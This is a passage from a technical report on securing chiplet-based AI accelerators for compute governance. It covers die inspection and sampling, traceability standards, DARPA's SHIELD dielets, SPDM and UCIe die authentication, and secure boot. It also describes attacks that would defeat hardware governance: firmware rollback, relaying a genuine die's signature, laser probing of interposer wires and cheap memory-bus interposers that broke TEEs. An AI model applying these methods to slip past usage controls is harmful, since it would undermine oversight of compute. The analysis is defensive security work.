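Electrical testing is the most direct way to find dies that fail their specification. The test applies known inputs and checks the outputs, speed and power consumption, often at high and low temperatures. The foundry normally tests the whole wafer. A package designer who wants to repeat the test on purchased dies needs wafer-testing equipment, a separate test for each type of chiplet and the test patterns from each chiplet's maker. Vashistha and colleagues point out that the maker can refuse to supply the patterns.

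False alarms also matter when bad dies are rare. Suppose 1% of a lot of 10,000 dies are bad, and a test detects 95% of them but also flags 2% of the good ones. It will flag 95 bad dies and 198 good ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged dies are fine. The packager would then need a second test, or would have to throw away about two good dies for every bad one. Buyers therefore need to know a laboratory's false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate.

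Recycled dies can pass ordinary electrical tests, but their transistors slow down with use. An ageing sensor, sometimes called a silicon odometer, makes this measurable. One common design contains two ring oscillators, which are loops of inverters that switch back and forth at a frequency set by their transistors' speed. One oscillator runs whenever the die is on, and the other runs only during a measurement. If their frequencies are f₁ and f₂, the amount of wear is roughly

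(f₂ − f₁) / f₂.

The two oscillators always differ slightly, even when new. If manufacturing variation alone can produce a 1% difference, the inspector can't attribute a 0.5% difference to use, unless the factory recorded the starting values. The die's designer also has to include the sensor, because a buyer can't add one to an existing chiplet.

Ordinary memory might serve as a crude substitute, because ageing adds noise to the start-up pattern that SRAM PUFs rely on. Temperature changes also add noise, so an inspector would need the original reading and would have to repeat it at the same temperature. Masoumian and colleagues measured the effect of ageing, and Zeinzinger and colleagues measured the effect of temperature, but neither group tried to detect recycled parts, so their results don't include an error rate for such a test. If a die stores the inverse of its start-up pattern to keep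 its PUF stable, that would also hide much of this evidence of use.

### Images and destructive samples

Inspectors can examine a bare die without switching it on. X-rays show metal, including solder left over from an earlier package. Acoustic microscopy sends ultrasound into the part and records the reflections from cracks and gaps between layers. Both methods work best with a genuine die for comparison and are easier before assembly. Vashistha and colleagues note that acoustic microscopy cannot detect the tiny bumps joining a die to an interposer, and that an inspector may have to open the finished package to find a problem.

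The most thorough inspection destroys the die. A laboratory removes its layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and compares the images with the intended layout. The same method can find some hardware trojans, but it takes skilled engineers a long time. The package designer also usually doesn't have the layout, because the chiplet's maker keeps it secret. As of 2022, when Vashistha and colleagues wrote, no independent organisation could make the comparison for both sides.

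Since nobody can destroy every die, the buyer takes a random sample. If a fraction p of a large lot is bad, the chance that a sample of n dies includes at least one bad die is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of finding a problem requires checking about 3/p dies, or about 3,000 if the problem affects 0.1% of the lot.

The formula holds only if the laboratory recognises every bad die it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the effective p is 0.5%, and the chance of finding one in a sample of 300 falls to 78%. The sample also has to be random, because a seller who knows which tray the inspector will open can put good dies in it.

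Sampling can reveal a bad lot but is unlikely to catch a targeted swap. If one die in a lot of 10,000 is malicious, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. The test would also be expensive, because 300 Rubin compute dies are enough for 150 packages.

### What the standards cover

The main inspection standard for electronic parts of uncertain origin is *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), from the engineering standards body SAE International. It is for buyers who cannot trace a part back to its original manufacturer through an unbroken chain. Separate documents cover the individual methods, and Heinichen, in *SAE AS6171 Test Methods Standard*, counted 11 at publication. The document on electrical testing sets minimum requirements for laboratories and includes burn-in, which means running a part under stress to expose early failures.

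SAE International says in AS6171 that "no amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic." Only a known, unbroken chain of custody could do that. SAE also says that the tests may find malicious tampering but that it did not design the standard for this purpose.

SAE International's *AS6171/2A Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017) may not suit bare dies. It covers weight, dimensions, surface texture and signs of remarking. Its scope lists leaded components, microcircuits, multi-chip modules and hybrids, and users must develop additional criteria for other parts. The list does not name bare dies, and tests for repainted packages are of little use on them, so a laboratory would probably have to adapt the procedure.

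Standards for identifying and tracing parts fit bare dies better. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, has several, and they do different jobs:

- E142, or SEMI's *Specification for Substrate Mapping*, sets out the data for maps of wafers, frames, strips and trays. Huntley, in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain*, explains that the same model can describe a multi-die package and the system around it.
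- T19, or SEMI's *Specification for Device Marking*, expressly includes bare dies.
- T20 lets anyone in the supply chain check an unpredictable serial code, but SEMI excludes the tracing of products from its scope.
- T23, or SEMI's *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (2019), follows a device's ID from manufacture to the final system, including multi-chip and 3D structures.
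- T26, or SEMI's *Specification for Electronic Supply Chain Traceability Using Distributed Ledger Technology*, dates from September 2025. It defines a shared record of transactions, with counterfeit detection and compliance with export rules among its intended uses.

For purchasing, IEC's *Semiconductor die products* (2010) also covers bare dies and lists the identity, test and handling data that should come with them.

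Semiconductor Engineering reports that assembly companies, which have thin profit margins, were reluctant to adopt the E142 standard. Huntley, whose employer PDF Solutions sells systems for it, told the magazine that some are now losing business because they don't comply. Full compliance would establish only that the records are complete and consistent. A shared ledger can prevent a company from changing an old entry without being noticed, but someone still has to check that each physical die matches its record.

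### SHIELD: an identity the size of a dust speck

The US defence research agency DARPA once tried to solve that problem by adding a tiny authentication chip to each component. It announced the programme, Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD), in February 2014 (DARPA, 2014). The chip, called a dielet, was to measure 100 by 100 micrometres, contain a full encryption engine and tamper sensors, and cost less than a cent. By January 2015, DARPA had awarded $12.3 million to Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to SRI International and $4.1 million to Draper Laboratory (Defense One, *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program*, 2015).

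The dielet had no battery. An inspector would hold a probe near the component, and the probe's radio signal would power the dielet and connect it to a server. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes unpowered sensors that would record attempts to open, desolder or image the component. The designers also meant the dielet to be fragile, so that a counterfeiter could not remove it intact and put it in another package.

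A 300 mm wafer has room for about seven million squares of this size, before allowing for the cuts between them, so the silicon itself could be very cheap. Such small pieces were also hard to handle, so DARPA had researchers make dummy dielets just to learn how to cut, sort, pick up and place them.

By July 2018, SRI had a working dielet made in TSMC's 28 nm process. Bernstein and colleagues show it being placed in a small well in the package of a Xilinx programmable chip. The factory gave each dielet a 256-bit secret key and stored a copy on a server. To check a part, the server sent a challenge, and the dielet used its key to compute the response. The exchange took one or two seconds, including the internet connection. Northrop Grumman's team was developing a version in a 14 nm process.

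The technology reached the demonstration stage. In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, DARPA programme manager Serge Leef put its cost at under one cent, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices. Leef was still looking for organisations to adopt it, and suggested that it could also authenticate medicines, rare wines and luxury goods. DARPA now lists SHIELD as complete and names no resulting product.

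Even if dielets had been widely adopted, they would not have revealed a recycled or substituted die that the packager had already installed. Authenticating a dielet shows that the dielet is genuine, and its sensors may show that nobody has opened the package since the dielet was added. Bernstein and colleagues also proposed building the dielet's circuit into unused space on the chip itself, which would give a bare die an identity before assembly. That would require the die designer's cooperation, and it would still not distinguish a new die from a used one.

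## Authenticating dies and their firmware at start-up

Inspection before assembly cannot catch a die that someone swaps afterwards, and it does not cover firmware, which may change many times during a package's life. The package therefore needs to check its dies each time it powers up. Usually one die starts first, verifies its own firmware, and then requires each of the others to prove its identity and report which firmware it has loaded.

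### One exchange, step by step

The main standard for this exchange is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computer hardware, developed it for separate components in a server, but the same messages work between dies. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2024) lists these messages in order. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

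Suppose a lead die, L, has to authenticate a second die, D. L first requests D's SPDM version and capabilities, and the two agree on which cryptographic algorithms to use. Nothing protects these first messages, so an attacker on the wire could delete the strong algorithms from the list, leaving the dies to settle on a weak one. SPDM lets L detect this two steps later, when D signs a record of the messages so far.

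Next, D sends its certificate chain. The maker's root key signs the first certificate, and the key in each certificate signs the next, down to the last, which contains D's public key. L already holds the root public key and checks every signature in the chain. This stops an impostor from generating a key pair and presenting it as a genuine die's. But certificates are public, so an impostor could send a copy of D's chain.

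L therefore sends a challenge containing a fresh random number. D adds a random number of its own and returns the signature

s = Sign(sk, A ‖ B ‖ C),

where sk is D's private key, A is the opening negotiation, B is the certificate exchange and C is the challenge and the rest of the reply. An impostor with only the certificate cannot produce s, and the random number rules out a replay, as in attestation. If an attacker edited the list of algorithms, L's record of A differs from D's and the signature fails. L should still reject weak algorithms outright, since an attacker might be able to forge a signature made with one.

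L then requests measurements, which are mostly hashes of the firmware D has loaded. They can also include D's configuration, whether debugging is enabled, and the firmware's security version number. D signs the measurements together with a new random number from L, so a die relaying the message cannot replace a bad hash with a good one. This signature is optional in SPDM. If L doesn't request it and the two dies have no protected session, any die along the route could have changed the measurements.

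Finally, the dies agree on session keys, without which an attacker could let D answer the challenge and then cut in with forged messages. L picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, and D picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ, where g is a public value. Both can compute gᵃᵇ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ cannot feasibly do so. Each die derives the same symmetric keys from gᵃᵇ and a hash of the conversation. D signs its part of the exchange, which prevents an attacker in the middle from substituting another value. This signature also authenticates D, so L can skip the separate challenge and go straight to the key exchange.

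In this example only D has proved its identity. SPDM also supports mutual authentication, which D needs if it will accept firmware or settings from L. A die too small for public-key arithmetic can use a variant in which both sides already share a symmetric key.

### Carrying the messages between dies

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for links between dies. Since version 2.0, it has included a management network that operates separately from the application data. According to Negi and Dixit's *From Discovery To High-Speed Delivery*, circuits called management elements send and receive packets, a fabric connects the elements within one chiplet, and ports lead to the neighbouring chiplets. One element, the management director, discovers and configures the others. Das Sharma's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* also describes it as the root of trust for managing the package.

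SPDM messages can travel over another DMTF protocol, the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP). *Enabling an Open Chiplet Ecosystem with UCIe* (Ahlvers and Rea, 2024) lists both among the protocols for managing chiplets. *Mastering UCIe 2.0* (Dixit and Negi, 2025) describes the layers that UCIe adds. A management transport packet carries the routing information and enforces access rules. Port messages wrap these packets, split long ones and control the flow. On the main data link, port messages travel in fixed-size blocks called flits. Under a joint work plan from DMTF (2023), the rules for carrying MCTP over UCIe's sideband, a slow auxiliary link, were due in 2024.

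The sideband is fast enough for authentication. It carries 800 megabits per second in each direction, so a 3 kB certificate chain takes about 30 microseconds, ignoring packet overhead. A megabyte of firmware takes about 10 milliseconds. UCIe 2.0 also allows a dedicated eight-lane management link, which at 256 gigabits per second would carry the same firmware in about 31 microseconds.

The route messages take matters more than the speed. If the dies form a chain, messages to the far end pass through every die in between. A hostile die among them can't forge the far die's signature, but it can drop messages and make the far die appear to be missing. UCIe 3.0 extended the sideband's reach from 25 to 100 mm on ordinary package substrates so that the lead die can connect directly to each of the others. Das Sharma (2025), in *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification*, gives better security as one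 reason for the change.

### What UCIe offered from one version to the next

| Version | Released | Features that bear on security |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2022 | Link-level fault reporting and register access; security left to the protocols that run over the link |
| 1.1 | August 2023 | Health monitoring and repair of links |
| 2.0 | August 2024 | Management network with a director and access rules; standard routes for testing and debugging |
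| 3.0 | August 2025 | Start-up firmware delivered by the lead die; longer sideband; emergency shutdown signal |
| 4.0 | November 2026 | Trusted reports of each chiplet's state; management channels protected against alteration |

The UCIe Consortium's Hot Chips tutorial *Software Manageability & Security* (2023) listed counterfeit chiplets, altered firmware, leaked keys, probing and open debug ports as threats. The lead die, which the slides call the anchor, must contain the main root of trust and carry out secure boot, measurement and attestation. Every other die must have its own small root of trust, called "RoT-Lite", to manage its keys and enforce the policies that the anchor loads. Dies must never send secret keys to each other unencrypted.

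Those requirements came from a tutorial, and the specification that followed doesn't enforce them. Das Sharma states that manageability is optional in UCIe 2.0, and the security functions are part of it, so they are optional too. Two dies can therefore follow the standard and exchange data at full speed without having a standard way to authenticate each other. A buyer has to ask which optional features a chiplet includes, because UCIe compatibility doesn't guarantee that it has the security functions.

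UCIe 2.0 also created a risk by providing routes from the package pins to the test and debugging circuits of dies inside the package. Engineers need these routes because they can't attach a logic analyser inside a finished package, but an attacker who gains access to them may be able to read memory or halt a processor on a die that has no pins of its own.

Hardware overhead was also an obstacle. The 2023 tutorial called for management features with an extremely small footprint and protocols simple enough that not every chiplet would need a processor. A full SPDM exchange with certificates and public-key signatures fits poorly with those goals, at least for a simple I/O or memory chiplet.

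### Trust agents, debug locks and state reports

UCIe's answer is an engineering change notice, a formal amendment between main versions, with three parts. UCIe Consortium's *Specifications* describes them as follows:

- The Chiplet Trust Agent (CTA) is a security-hardened module in each chiplet. It provides security services and derives keys together with a Security Director, the element that oversees security for the whole package.
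- Chiplet Security State and Control (CSSC) reports which stage of its life a chiplet is in, and gives standard control over its test and debug interfaces.
- Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State (TRoCS) lets the Security Director verify cryptographically that a chiplet is in the expected state, both at start-up and during operation.

The notice defines life-cycle states for manufacturing, integration, field operation, failure analysis and end of life. A die must allow different access at each stage. The foundry needs access to nearly everything on a new die to test it, and the packager needs some of that access to test the assembly. The debug ports should be closed on a die in a data centre, or the die's owner could wait for secure boot to finish and then change the firmware in memory. If the die fails, the maker's engineers need the ports open again.

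An owner who can put a working die into the failure-analysis state may get the access that the field state denies. A sensible design would require the maker's authorisation and erase the die's secrets before opening the ports. It would also make end of life irreversible, so a scrapped die can't return to service with a valid identity.

For the state reports, the consortium chose symmetric keys. It names HMAC (a standard way to compute a tag from a key and a message), SHA-based hashes and key-derivation methods from NIST. A typical scheme built from these parts starts with a secret K shared by the Security Director and one chiplet's trust agent. Both derive a separate key for state reports,

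K′ = KDF(K, chiplet ID ‖ "state report"),

where KDF is a key-derivation function. The Director sends a fresh random number n, and the trust agent returns

t = HMAC(K′, n ‖ state).

The Director stores the expected state, for example "field operation, debug closed, firmware version 7". It computes the tag for that state and compares it with the tag it received. If the debug port is open, the tags differ. Because K′ serves only one purpose, a leak of K′ does not reveal K or the keys derived from K for other purposes.

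Shared-key tags need far less circuitry than public-key signatures. A trust agent would need little more than storage for its key and a hashing block like the one in InterPUF, the interposer fingerprint. But the Director can compute every tag itself, so an outside inspector who sees a valid tag can't tell whether the chiplet or the Director produced it, and can't check it at all without the key. The inspector therefore has to rely on the Director to sign an honest summary, whereas SPDM lets each die sign its own report. If the Director were compromised, a regulator who suspects the package's owner couldn't trust the reports from any of the dies.

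The two dies also need a way to obtain K. The packaging company could install it, or the dies could set it up through one SPDM session and afterward use the reports, which take less computation. If an attacker is present at that first pairing, the later tags authenticate the attacker's die.

The consortium doesn't date the notice but lists it after version 3.0, so it was probably published between August 2025 and November 2026. TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*, a press release of 12 November 2026, presents TRoCS as part of UCIe 4.0 but doesn't name the trust agent or CSSC. Neither document names a product that uses any of the three. Chips take years to design, so accelerators on sale in December 2026 are unlikely to have them. Rubin also connects its compute dies with NVIDIA's own link.

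### Secure boot on every die

Secure boot on a single chip protects one processor that loads one chain of firmware, but a package may have a dozen processors, each with its own chain. Giving every die a flash chip for its firmware would be expensive, so UCIe 3.0 lets the lead die distribute it. As Das Sharma describes it, the lead die fetches the firmware, for instance from an external flash chip, and starts the sideband network. It then writes the first changeable firmware into each waiting die through a simple set of registers. Each die boots from this image and can request further updates over a faster route.

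The important design choice is which die checks the firmware's signature. If only the lead die does, the second die runs any firmware it receives, including code from an attacker who has tapped the link or replaced the lead die. If the second die checks the signature itself against a public key in its own fuses, a hostile lead die can withhold firmware but can't make it run a forgery. The second die has to copy the whole image into memory that no other die can write to and check it there. Otherwise, an attacker could supply good firmware for the check and change it before it runs. According to Das Sharma's slides, the UCIe mechanism can support this process, but the chiplet designer decides whether to use it.

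To reject old firmware with a valid signature, each die also needs its own minimum version number, v_min. It should run an image m only if

Verify(pk, m, s) succeeds and version(m) ≥ v_min.

The signature has to cover the version number, or an attacker could relabel an old image as a new one. Designers often store v_min in fuses, burning one more each time it rises. 32 fuses allow only 32 increases over the die's life, so makers tend to reserve increases for security fixes. The die should burn the fuse only after the new version has started successfully, because once the fuse is burned, the die can't return to the old version if the new one fails.

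Some chiplets have no fuses, so they have nowhere to store v_min. The lead die can store it for them, but that protection disappears if someone replaces the lead die or moves the chiplet to another package.

### One stale die among sound ones

A package might have a lead die, two compute dies and an I/O die. All four should run firmware version 7, which fixes a flaw in how the I/O die handles network packets. The owner restores version 6 on the I/O die alone. Secure boot still succeeds, because nobody has burned the fuse to raise that die's v_min above 5.

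The SPDM exchange also succeeds, because the certificate is genuine, the signature is correct, and the I/O die reports the correct hash for version 6. But version 6 is out of date, which the lead die can detect only by comparing the hash with a current list of approved versions. If the owner has also restored an old list on the lead die, the comparison passes. A remote verifier with its own list would detect both changes, provided it also receives the lead die's measurements.

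One weak die can compromise the package. The I/O die may have direct access to memory that the compute dies use, so an attacker who exploits the old flaw could change data or instructions there. The compute dies would still report the correct hashes because their own firmware was intact at start-up. To guard against this, the lead die can keep the I/O die's links closed until it has installed version 7, reset the I/O die and authenticated it again.

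Firmware versions that are each safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose a package has five types of die, and the maker has approved three firmware versions for each. That allows 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the maker has probably tested only a few of them. If the lead die sends a remote verifier a single hash over all the measurements, the verifier has to store one value for every permitted combination. A signed list with one entry per die is longer, but it lets the verifier see which die is out of date.

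Replaced firmware is harder to detect than old firmware if it can lie about its own hash. An attacker who finds a flaw in secure boot could load altered code that simply returns the approved value. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a design that UCIe's change notice follows, makes this more difficult. Permanent code on the die hashes the first firmware before running it and computes

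C = HMAC(U, hash(firmware)),

where U is a secret unique to the die. It then blocks access to U until the next reset. The die derives its signing key from C, so altered firmware gets a different C and cannot sign with the old key. DICE has two limits. It can't help if the attacker controls the permanent code, and code that breaks in after start-up can use the key belonging to the firmware it has taken over. Measuring again during operation narrows that second gap only if hardware outside the compromised firmware does the measuring.

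### One authority or several

In all these designs, one lead die controls authentication. This keeps the other dies small and puts the policy in one place, but every decision depends on the lead die. If it breaks, the package won't start, and if someone replaces it, the replacement can approve anything. The lead die's designer may also have to hold secret identifying data from rival chiplet makers.

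Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, who later designed InterPUF, proposed two alternatives in 2025, *SAFE-SiP* and *AuthenTree*. Like InterPUF, both use multi-party computation to compare a chiplet's secret identifier with the enrolled value. SAFE-SiP, which needs no dedicated security chiplet, garbles the identifiers. In the usual form of garbling, one party replaces each possible bit with a random label and encrypts the comparison circuit to match. The other party can run the circuit on the labels and learn the result, but can't tell which labels stand for 0 and which for 1.

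AuthenTree spreads the checking over several integrator chiplets arranged as a tree. Each group computes a joint result and passes it up the tree, so the number of rounds grows slowly with package size. In a binary tree, 12 chiplets would need four levels and 100 would need seven.

The researchers evaluated each design on five benchmark packages:

| | SAFE-SiP | AuthenTree |
|---|---|---|
| Added area | 3.05% on average | From 0.48%, or about 7,000 µm² |
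| Added power | Described as minimal | Under 0.5% |
| Time to authenticate | No headline figure | Under 1 microsecond |
| Other result | 2¹⁹² operations to break by search | Up to 700 times faster than earlier schemes |

The percentages depend on the size of the benchmark designs, which are much smaller than an AI accelerator. If 7,000 µm² is 0.48% of a design, the whole design covers only about 1.5 mm². On an 800 mm² compute die, the same block would take up less than 0.001%. A search of 2¹⁹² operations is infeasible, so an attacker would look for a leaked secret or a flaw in the protocol instead.

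The latency figure needs more caution. InterPUF, published a year later by the same researchers, puts the joint computation alone at 5 to 30 microseconds. The protocols may divide the work differently, but a gap that large suggests the result depends heavily on what the estimate includes. Either delay would be negligible at start-up, so measurements on fabricated chiplets from different makers would be more useful than a simulation showing lower latency.

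AuthenTree partly achieves its aim of working without centralised trust. No single chiplet has to see the others' secrets, and one corrupt integrator chiplet shouldn't be able to approve a fake. However, someone still has to record the correct identifiers at enrolment and decide which makers to accept. The guarantees of multi-party computation also fail if too many participants collude, so having several integrator chiplets adds little if one company supplies them all or they share a flaw. Something must also act on the result, and if that is a single controller holding the reset line, an attacker can target the controller instead of the tree.

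Public-key signatures already solve part of the same problem, since a lead die can check an SPDM response without learning the other die's secret. The case for AuthenTree therefore depends on chiplets too small to support such signatures and on packages whose makers don't trust one another's lead die. An owner trying to escape a limit on use is a different kind of adversary, who has physical access to every participating die and gains nothing from the chiplet makers' distrust of each other.

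### What a correct answer leaves open

A die with a hardware trojan can still pass every check because the measurements cover its firmware, not its circuits. Authentication can even help the attacker if the lead die opens links to memory as soon as it receives the die's answer.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the die is in this package. A fake die could forward the lead die's challenge over a hidden connection to a genuine die on another board and return the genuine signature. The fresh random number doesn't prevent this, because the genuine die signs it. Timing might reveal the relay, but ten metres of cable adds only about 100 nanoseconds to the round trip. If a signature takes a millisecond, that delay is 0.01% of the total and easily lost in normal variation. If the dies instead used a symmetric tag that takes one microsecond, the same delay would be 10% and much easier to detect,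 provided the lead die can measure response times that precisely.

A genuine die in the right package may still not be the one running the computation. If a small guard die authenticates on behalf of the whole accelerator, the owner could leave it in place and run the computation on a compute die that the guard doesn't control. Session keys reduce this risk if the dies also use them to encrypt the working data, because the die that authenticated must then be an endpoint of that traffic. Making the compute die depend on the guard still requires pairing the two.

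## Probing and tapping the wires inside a package

Session keys protect a link only if the dies use them to encrypt their traffic. A designer may leave links inside the package unencrypted, believing that nobody can reach the wires. The risk depends on how the maker built the package and on whether the attacker wants to read, change or redirect the data.

### What the attacker has to reach

Pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring connections. At a pitch of p micrometres, a square grid has (1,000/p)² connections per square millimetre, so halving the pitch quadruples the density. The chiplet interfaces of Intel, TSMC and AMD, which run over interposers and bridges, have pitches of 35 to 55 µm, according to *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (Deric, Mitard and colleagues, 2024). The UCIe standard allows 100 to 130 µm on an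 ordinary substrate. Makers can also bond dies directly, copper pad to copper pad, at about 9 µm.

The last two columns of the table are judgements from the geometry, not measurements. A socketed memory module is included for comparison.

| Construction | Pitch | Connections per mm² | Listening | Altering or rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory module in a socket | 850 µm | About 1 | Plug in an adapter | Use the same adapter |
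| Substrate traces | 100–130 µm | 59–100 | Circuit-board tools may be enough | Feasible for a few wires |
| Silicon interposer | 35–55 µm | 331–816 | Needs an ion beam or a laser microscope | A few wires at a time, with an ion beam |
| Embedded bridge | 35–55 µm | 331–816 | As above, but the wires are shorter and mostly under the dies | As above, after cutting into the substrate |
| Directly bonded dies | 9 µm or less | 12,000 or more | Only through the circuits at either end | Means separating the dies, which would probably destroy them |

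These packages also contain many wires. In the chip that Deric and colleagues studied, 17,280 wires connect each die to its neighbour. A stack of HBM4, the memory in Rubin, has 2,048 data wires, so Rubin's eight stacks have 16,384. An attacker has to reach nearly all of them to divert all the memory traffic, but may be able to steal a key by reaching only the few wires that carry it.

Altering a single signal may defeat a governance mechanism. In *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe flexHEG, a proposal in which an auditable guarantee processor checks an accelerator's use against agreed rules. They expect signals that stay within the main chip to be much harder to modify, and a processor added later to be easier to disconnect. A guarantee processor on its own die inside the package is harder to tamper with than one added later, but easier than one built into the main chip.

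### Touching the wire

Contact probing means exposing a wire and placing a fine needle on it. The usual equipment is a probe station and, for small wires, a focused ion beam. The beam can also cut a wire or join it to another, so it is the laboratory tool best suited to altering and rerouting. Helfmeier and colleagues used a focused ion beam to clone an SRAM PUF, but they edited circuits on a die, not the wiring between dies.

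Even laboratories working for the chip's maker have trouble reaching the wiring between dies. *EOTPR Fine pitch probing for die-to-die interconnect failure analysis* (2025) reports that engineers can't directly access these connections from the package substrate, so they struggle to locate breaks. They send a pulse along the connection and time its reflection. This can locate a fault but doesn't recover the data the connection carries. A probe also adds electrical load, which slows the signal and may stop a fast link from working.

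### Reading through the back of a die

Optical readout needs no contact with the wire. The dies in an accelerator normally sit face down, so removing the lid exposes their backs. Silicon transmits infrared light above 1 µm, and *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) notes that failure-analysis laboratories worldwide have equipment that exploits this. The main instrument is a laser scanning microscope, which an analyst can hold on one point to record the signal there, because the voltage on a transistor slightly changes the light it reflects. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) describes a variant that reads stored values even when nothing is switching.

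Researchers have recovered secrets this way, mostly from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can configure. Deric and colleagues cite a 2017 attack that extracted the complete plaintext of an encrypted configuration file from a 28 nm FPGA, and a 2018 attack that read keys from an FPGA's battery-backed memory. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) mentions a reading of 14 nm SRAM. In *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), AMD acknowledges that an attacker could recover plaintext configuration data from its 7-series FPGAs. It considers the attack outside the threat model for those chips and advises customers to maintain good physical security.

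Deric and colleagues were the first to try optical readout on the wires between dies. They targeted AMD's VU9P, a commercial FPGA with three 16 nm dies on a 65 nm interposer, and assumed an attacker who rents the microscope and buys everything else off the shelf. They needed a couple of hours to find the right circuits on an unfamiliar chip, and after that they could recognise the same structures within minutes. They then read the signals on individual wires of their choice.

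The laser doesn't read the wire itself but the transistor that drives it. Diffraction limits the smallest detail the microscope can separate to roughly

λ / (2 × NA) = 1.3 µm / (2 × 0.86) ≈ 0.76 µm,

where λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens collects. That is far too coarse to separate ordinary 16 nm transistors. But a driver for a wire several millimetres long has to be large, so it stands out. In the conference version of the work, Deric and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 34 for an interposer driver after 100 repetitions, compared with 12 for an ordinary register. A finer pitch therefore offers no direct protection against this method. Directly bonded dies should be harder to read because their short connections need smaller drivers.

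The experiment recovered test patterns, not a key. The signals switched at 100 MHz, whereas UCIe 3.0 allows up to 64 billion transfers per second on each wire. The researchers could also configure the FPGA to help them find their targets, which nobody can do with an accelerator's fixed circuits. They argue that an attacker could find the targets in a fixed chip by similar steps, but they didn't test this. Heat is another obstacle, because the FPGA idled at 65 to 75 °C without its heatsink, and a large accelerator under load produces more than a kilowatt.

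The microscope also has to average many repetitions of the same data. This is possible for a fixed key that crosses the link at every start-up or model weights that the chip loads repeatedly, but not for a session key that changes each time. Reading every wire would also be slow, since 17,280 wires would take 12 days at one minute each.

Detecting the laser is difficult. At full power it warmed the driver enough to delay the signal by 0.792 picoseconds. Sensors on the FPGA could measure that change but couldn't reliably distinguish it from ordinary heating, and a weaker beam causes less delay. InterPUF's coarser route check would probably miss the laser too. Deric and colleagues suggest combining the data with fresh random bits, which the sending die transmits alongside it. Repetitions of the same data would then look different, which defeats averaging but doesn't stop an attacker with a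 live tap on both the data and the random bits.

UCIe's own scrambling is weak protection against probing, because the scrambling sequence is part of the specification and anyone who has the specification can undo it. Its purpose is to keep the electrical signal well balanced, although Bhatnagar, Mota and Neustadter (2025), in *Why Electrical Design Matters in Chiplet Architectures*, write for the UCIe Consortium that it makes probing far more difficult.

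### Power from the back of the die

The newest manufacturing processes deliver power through metal on the back of the die, which blocks light. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) predicts that laser probing and photon-emission imaging, the most important traditional methods, will stop working on these dies. Laboratories are redeveloping electron-beam probing as a replacement. It needs a direct line of sight, so someone has to cut access holes with an ion beam first. Cutting them adds cost, risks destroying the die, and leaves damage that an inspector might find.

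Rubin doesn't have this protection, because TSMC's 3 nm processes deliver power from the front. Protection may be uneven in later packages. If a compute die has backside power but the I/O chiplet at the other end of the link uses an older process, an attacker can try to read the same traffic at the I/O chiplet. Memory stacks are better protected, because the upper dies block the view of the base die.

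### Putting a device in the path

In 2025, researchers showed that a cheap device placed between a processor and its memory could defeat a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. They attacked Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP on server processors with socketed memory modules.

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had already listened on this path to recover patterns of memory access, as described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. The cost of their attack is usually put at around $170,000. The 2025 attacks were far cheaper. KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the device cost less than €50 and leaves no trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes a passive device made from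 second-hand electronics. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended that approach to DDR5, the current generation of server memory.

| Attack | Memory | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Extracted protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD TEE |

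With an Intel attestation key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false report for any machine. They also presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads with no TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's confidential-computing checks. They did not have to break the GPU or tap its memory. This was a practical example of the relay problem, since the genuine signature came from a GPU that was not doing the work.

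All three attacks depended on a weakness in the encryption. The processor computes

C = E(K, a, m),

where K is the key, a is the memory address and m is the data. Writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext C. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and, over time, work out what some of them are. Battering RAM went further and made two addresses lead to the same memory location.

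Adding a number that changes with every write would prevent the repetition. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did this, but Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped it to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the encryption engine.

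Intel says that the *TEE.fail* attack (2025) does not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD takes the same view, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix. Some TEE users have responded by checking that a processor is in a trusted data centre. This helps customers who trust the data centre's operator, but in AI governance the operator may be the suspect.

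### What would have to change for HBM

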